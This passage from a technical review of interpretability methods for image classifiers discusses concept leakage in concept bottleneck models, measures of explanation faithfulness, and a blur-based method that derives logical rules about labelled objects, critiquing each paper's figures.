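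Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose comparing labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. By this measure they prefer Grounding DINO, at 0.142, to CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. But Grounding DINO's labels led to the 4% in the table, by far the worst result. The concept layers were not all trained the same way, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a strong reason not to choose a labelling model by this measure alone.

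For concepts learned from a separate collection, the method trains a classifier on the network's features to distinguish that collection's images from the new task's. The easier they are to distinguish, the more the concept layer's accuracy should drop. The correlation between ease of distinction and the drop in accuracy was above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 in a test on birds, but the bird test paired only two collections of images with each other and with themselves. The method's practical advantage is that it doesn't require concept labels for the new task.

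Wrong concepts and leakage are separate problems. In the first row of the table, the concept layer predicts every concept correctly, but the learned classifier still uses extra information in the scores. The correct rule can't use that information, so by the same measure it has no leakage in any row, even where the concepts are badly wrong.

### Matching the top class is a weak test

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) study methods that discover concepts in a trained network without labels, including CRAFT, which the VisionLogic user study used for comparison. These methods give each concept a direction in the network's feature space and an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja add up the concept values, weighted by importance, and check how closely the totals reproduce the network's scores for all the classes.

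They tested this measure on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. A class's weights in the last layer can be split into a direction and a length, and using the length as the importance reproduces the scores exactly. When they kept the directions but replaced the lengths with random numbers, the highest-scoring class stayed the same on 97.5% of images, but the rank correlation between the two sets of class scores fell from 1.00 to 0.13.

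This change would hardly have affected a fidelity score based only on the top class. Similarly, refitting the weights of J-Miner's scorecards to the true labels left fidelity almost unchanged.

Kumar and Ahuja's main measure is half the total difference between the two sets of class probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. They applied it to seven discovery methods on an object-recognition task, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders did best, with a difference of 0.195 and a matching top class on 99.2% of images. CRAFT matched the top class on 90.6% of images but had a difference of 0.878. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods they tested is faithful.

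That verdict may be too harsh, because the measure also penalises differences in confidence. Dividing all the class scores by ten would make the probabilities much more even, so the measured error would be large, although the classes would stay in the same order.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and stays separate from the part of the model that a person changes when correcting a concept.

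Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises any error in the predicted class that remains when all the known concepts are set to their true values. The model therefore learns to use corrections together with the other information it has stored.

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 extra unlabeled features. It classified 73.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. It predicted the concepts about as well, scoring 93.7 against the other model's 93.9 on a standard measure of how well scores separate present from absent concepts. It also improved more when people supplied correct concepts.

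Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts, close to the 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0. The paper presents this as a strong sign that the two models use concepts similarly.

The weights alone don't show that features with small weights can be ignored, because the contributions of 500 such features can add up to a large total. The accuracy figures suggest that they do, since only the leaky model is right on at least 25.7% of the photographs. A rule written with the 22 named concepts would probably fail to explain many of those correct answers.

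Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either. This is hard to accept for a model whose last layer receives only 22 concept values, because those values completely determine its answers, though the answers are worse.

The two sides also disagree about what successful corrections prove. Espinosa Zarlenga treats them as evidence that a model uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues argue that a poor response to corrections proves leakage, but a good response doesn't rule it out. They found that more leakage can even go with better responses in models that represent each concept by a list of numbers. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even when its concepts don't account for its decisions, and a logical rule needs the concepts to account for them.

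Showing people a model's concepts can help them, at least when the model doesn't leak. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Their model had yes-or-no concepts and separately trained parts, so little leakage was possible. People were right on 76% of emails without help, 81% when they saw the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts, though the last two figures don't differ significantly. But on emails that the model got wrong, seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy from 55% to 68%.

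#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to round the concepts before the last layer uses them. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* gives some indirect evidence that this helps. When an ordinary concept bottleneck was tested on an unseen collection of skin images, its diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 points while its concept accuracy fell by less than one. We would expect this if the diagnosis had relied on leaked information that didn't carry over to the new images. But the concepts' F1 score, which gives more weight to detecting rare concepts, fell by 6 points, so worse concept predictions may explain part of the drop in diagnostic accuracy.

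Another remedy limits how much information about the image can reach the concept layer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this gave the lowest leakage of the methods it compared, even after many concepts were removed. But it used two older leakage scores, and Parisini and colleagues found that both give clearly non-zero values for models that can't leak. The result is encouraging but needs confirming with a better measure.

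### Keeping only the parts that a rule mentions

*Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, January 2026) avoids naming features by writing rules about labelled objects in the image and testing whether those objects are enough for the network's prediction. It accepts "bed AND wall, so bedroom" for a photograph only if the network's score for "bedroom" remains at least 95% of the original when everything except the bed and the wall is blurred.

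The method needs no access to the network's weights or features. For each photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into labelled objects or parts, using human annotations or a segmentation program.
2. Blur all of them, then restore one at a time and record the network's score for the predicted class.
3. Save any set of objects that reaches 95% of the original score. Of the sets that fall short, keep the three with the highest scores and try adding another object to each.
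4. Discard any saved set that still passes the test with fewer objects.

Each remaining set becomes a conjunction, and joining the conjunctions with OR gives a local rule. The rule has no NOTs, so it is in monotone disjunctive normal form (DNF). Most conjunctions contain about three objects. Because the search keeps only three candidates at each step, it can miss sufficient sets.

#### Class rules

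To build a rule for one class, the method repeatedly picks the conjunction that explains the most images not yet explained, until it has covered them all. The published rule for bedrooms begins

(bed) OR (wall AND bed) OR (wall AND background) OR (wall AND sofa) OR (wall)

The first two conjunctions account for 26% and 25% of the bedrooms. Vasu and colleagues point out that "bed OR (wall AND bed)" can't be simplified to "bed" here, as it would be in ordinary logic, because the bed alone was not enough on the second group of images. The class rule is therefore a summary of local explanations, and the 95% guarantee doesn't extend to every image with a bed.

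Rules for different classes can also overlap, since living rooms have walls and sofas too, so the researchers also build a single ordered list for all the classes. At each step, they add the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes on the images still unexplained, breaking ties in favor of the one that covers the most images. The list ends with a default class.

#### Fidelity and coverage

The researchers tested two networks on ten types of scene from ADE20K and on the objects in Pascal-Parts:

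| Images | Network | Ordered list agrees with network | Score left after removing all the rule's objects | Score kept with one conjunction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 11% | 99% |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 31% | 103% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 22% | 96% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 34% | 96% |

The last column is high partly because the search accepts only conjunctions that keep 95% of the score. The column before it is more informative. ViT-B keeps about a third of its score when every object in the rule is removed, so it evidently also uses something the rule leaves out.

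The 75.7% measures how often the list agrees with the network's answers, right or wrong, so it shouldn't be adjusted for the network's accuracy. Vasu and colleagues make this adjustment when they write that 75.7% corresponds to explaining about 85% of the network's behaviour, given that the network is about 90% accurate. The list disagrees with the network on about a quarter of the scenes and almost half of the Pascal-Parts images.

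The paper also reports that, for streets and bedrooms, 20 conjunctions were enough to explain about 85% of each class's validation images. This coverage figure doesn't measure how many images of other classes the same conjunctions would fit.

#### What the test adds to counting agreements

The test can expose a rule that matches the network's answers only because both are accurate at the task. If most bedrooms contain a lamp, "lamp, so bedroom" may match many of the network's answers even if the network ignores lamps. Blurring everything except the lamp would reveal this, because the score for "bedroom" would fall sharply. The test provides evidence about what the network uses because it measures how the network responds to a changed input.

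Counting agreements reveals a different fault. On 4% of the bedroom images, the wall alone was enough to keep the score, so the rule "if there is a wall, the room is a bedroom" passes the test on those images. The rule would be useless for classifying new images because every other kind of room also has walls.

The 95% test also measures only the predicted class's score. Blurring part of an image may remove evidence against a rival class, which could then overtake the predicted class even if the predicted class keeps 95% of its score. Like VisionLogic's noise tests, blurring also produces images unlike those in the training data, which is partly why Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests in general. Vasu and colleagues soften the edges of the blurred areas so that an object's outline is less likely to reveal what the object is, and they plan to replace the blur with realistic generated backgrounds.
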